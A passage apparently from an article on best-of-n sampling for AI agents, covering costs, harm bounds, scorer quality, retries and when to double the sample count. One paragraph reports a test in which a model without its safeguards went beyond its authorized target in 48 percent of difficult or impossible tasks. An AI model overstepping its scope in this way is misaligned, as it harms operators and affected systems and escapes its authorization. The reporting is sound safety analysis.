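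Price is another reason a company might replace an expensive model with a cheap one and a larger n. In tests by Brown and colleagues, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70 percent for $51. These figures hold only if the software can recognize a correct fix.

Suppose two companies sell competing agents and both use best-of-4. If one moves to best-of-64, its proxy scores improve by 1.3 standard deviations, and the other has a reason to follow. Once both have moved, neither has an advantage. Their customers may get somewhat better results, but each company's worst-case rate of rare harm is 16 times higher.

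A limit based on tolerated harm is easier to defend than a number chosen by habit. The bound n ≤ H/(D · p) from the previous section doesn't depend on a competitor's sample count. To raise n, someone would have to show that the reference policy does harm less often or argue openly for tolerating more harm. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance across a range of computing budgets, which would also let buyers compare models at the same setting.

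### Spending the computation on a better scorer

When the candidates include good answers that the software doesn't pick, improving the scorer usually helps more than raising n. In the bell-curve case, increasing the scorer's correlation with quality from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the best-of-16 gain from 0.88 to 1.24 standard deviations. Reaching that gain with the old scorer would require about 90 candidates and a ratio cap of 90.

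There is often room for such an improvement. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to grade-school math problems and found that over 90 percent of it was sound, even on problems the model rarely solved. A better scorer would therefore have had sound reasoning to identify. CodeMonkeys, a bug-fixing system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, generated a correct fix for 69.8 percent of bugs but selected one for only 57.4 percent. Final selection accounted for about 6 percent of its costs.

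More calls to the same kind of judge don't always help. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On GPQA, the vote raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On 500 problems from MATH, the vote made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight available judges.

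With many candidates, a vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it raises the acceptance rate proportionally more for wrong answers than for right ones. On the math problems, the nine-call vote accepted 5.2 percent more wrong answers and 2.6 percent more right ones. In such cases, a different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code, is more likely to help than another judge that makes the same mistakes.

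Even a strong scorer can fail on a new task. One scorer that combined many weaker judges and reward models reached 86 to 93 percent on the math problems, compared with 81 percent for judges alone. On GPQA it reached about 43 percent, below the 46 to 49 percent from a single judge call.

### When a cap makes an agent fail

With a low n, more tasks end without an acceptable result, especially if the software also applies a strict filter. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent, one unfiltered attempt fixed 32.5 percent of bugs. Requiring a language-model checker to rate the fix at least 50 percent likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two and a stricter one with four or more. That ranking is based only on successes, so an operator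 might still filter a single attempt if a bad fix would be harmful.

Failure can itself be a safety problem, because an agent that can't complete its task may exceed the scope it was given. OpenAI tested for this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An operator using a model like GPT-5.6 Sol should make it easy for the agent to report failure and hand the task to a person.

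Retries can also undo the limit, leaving a nominal setting of n = 1 no safer than n = 5. Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 percent of runs and does harm in one run in 1,000, whether or not it succeeds. At n = 1, a user who reruns it on a live system until it succeeds needs five runs on average, which results in about 5 harms per 1,000 tasks. At n = 5, if the software tries the five runs in a sandbox and applies one, the result is at most 5 harms per 1,000 tasks, and only about 1 if the scorer neither favors nor avoids harmful runs.

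The sandbox version completes 67 percent of tasks, and a person can take over the rest. Retries should count toward the same total as other draws. If a retry's prompt mentions the earlier failure, the operator should measure the harm rate with that prompt too.

### Deciding on the next doubling

An operator who is considering a move from n to 2n can work through these steps for each type of task:

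1. Check the fixed limits first. If 2n exceeds the count that the tolerated harm allows, or the calibrated peak in true quality, the answer is no.
2. Draw at least 2n candidates for each of several hundred test tasks and get trusted labels for them. Extrapolating from fewer draws is unreliable.
3. Use the same candidates to estimate how often each setting returns a correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing. Also record how often at least one candidate is correct.
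4. If the share of tasks with a correct candidate rises but the share with a correct answer returned doesn't, keep n and improve the scorer. If neither rises, try a better prompt, a longer run or a more capable model.
5. If more correct answers do come back, calculate the net gain per task:

V · (increase in correct answers) − C · (increase in wrong answers) − n · (price per draw) − n · p · L.

Here V is the value of a correct answer, C is the loss from an ordinary wrong answer, p is the reference's rate of serious harm, and L is the loss from each such harm. The last term is the worst-case bound on the added harm.

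Suppose the web shop's agent uses n = 8. Doubling to 16 would raise correct fixes from 60 to 66 percent and wrong fixes from 10 to 12 percent. A correct fix is worth $40, a wrong one costs $40 and a draw costs 10 cents. Per task, the extra correct fixes are worth $2.40, the extra wrong fixes cost 80 cents and the eight extra draws cost 80 cents. If p is one in 10 million and L is $500,000, the allowance for serious harm from the extra draws is 40 cents, which leaves a net gain of 40 cents per task. If a wrong fix cost $160 instead, the extra wrong fixes would cost $3.20, more than the extra correct fixes are worth, and the operator should stay at 8.

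The measured gain also has to be larger than its margin of error. If one task in ten switches between success and failure when n doubles, a 6-point gain has a margin of about 3 points with 500 test tasks and 6 points with 100 tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues quickly check whether a curve has flattened by dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, which is 0.30. They call growth weak if the result is below 1 percentage point, which corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points per doubling. The check can mislead when successes are rare. With s = 0.0005, going from 4 attempts to 8 adds only 0.2 points, yet 5,000 attempts would produce at least one success 92 percent of the time. A flat start is therefore not a reason to stop when the checker is exact and the problem is valuable.

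If the doubling passes, the software doesn't have to use every draw. With a checker that only accepts or rejects, it can stop at the first acceptance, which in Iyengar's tests saved 5 to 25 percent of the budget at about the same success rate. For numerical scores, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, assign a penalty to each draw and stop when the expected gain from another draw no longer exceeds it. If scores follow a bell curve and the penalty is 0.1 standard deviations, the best rule is to stop at the first candidate more than 0.9 standard deviations above average, which takes 5.4 draws on average. Their method learns the threshold as it draws and matched best-of-n with 15 to 35 percent fewer draws. Because the method relies on proxy scores, 2n should remain the maximum.
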